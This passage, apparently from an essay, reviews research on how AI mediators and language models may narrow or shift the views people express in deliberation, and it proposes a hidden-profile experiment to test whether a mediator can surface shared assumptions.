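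Tessler and colleagues tested whether their model had pushed participants toward one side of an issue. In the representative sample, they found some evidence that different groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, the share of people who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. If the model had caused these shifts, groups that saw more statements on one side should have moved further toward that side. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model did not explain the shifts. However, their estimate was in the direction expected from bias, and the test was probably too small to rule out a modest effect. The test also covered only bias for or against a proposal, so it could not detect an assumption that the model put into statements on both sides.

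Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. Although the study was not about deliberation, it gives some reason for concern about any method that asks the public to choose between answers from a model, because people cannot express a preference for an answer they never see.

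Using several models might not solve the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models a large collection of open-ended requests. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers. If three mediators from three companies drafted the same statement for the village, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

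There is also evidence that models can change what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, some with AI suggestions. Indian participants who had the suggestions wrote more like the Americans. A daughter who used a model to help describe her wish might likewise describe it in terms that suit women somewhere else.

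These three studies measured the range of models' answers and the style of people's writing. None of them measured whether using a model as a mediator reduces the number of moral views in a group, so that remains an inference. A mediator could also increase that number. A model trained on text from many countries has material about women who combined work with nursing, and might mention them to twelve people who had never heard of one. That would probably depend on its instructions, since instructions to find common ground do little to encourage a mediator to introduce ideas from outside the group.

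Researchers could study this with something like a hidden profile experiment. They would recruit groups whose members all accept some questionable assumption, then give one member of each group an experience or a fact that counts against it. Some groups would use an AI mediator that looks for the statement with the most support, others would use one instructed to ask what everyone is taking for granted, and the rest would talk without AI. The researchers could then count how often the groups discussed the assumption, and check whether people who questioned it still did so a month later.
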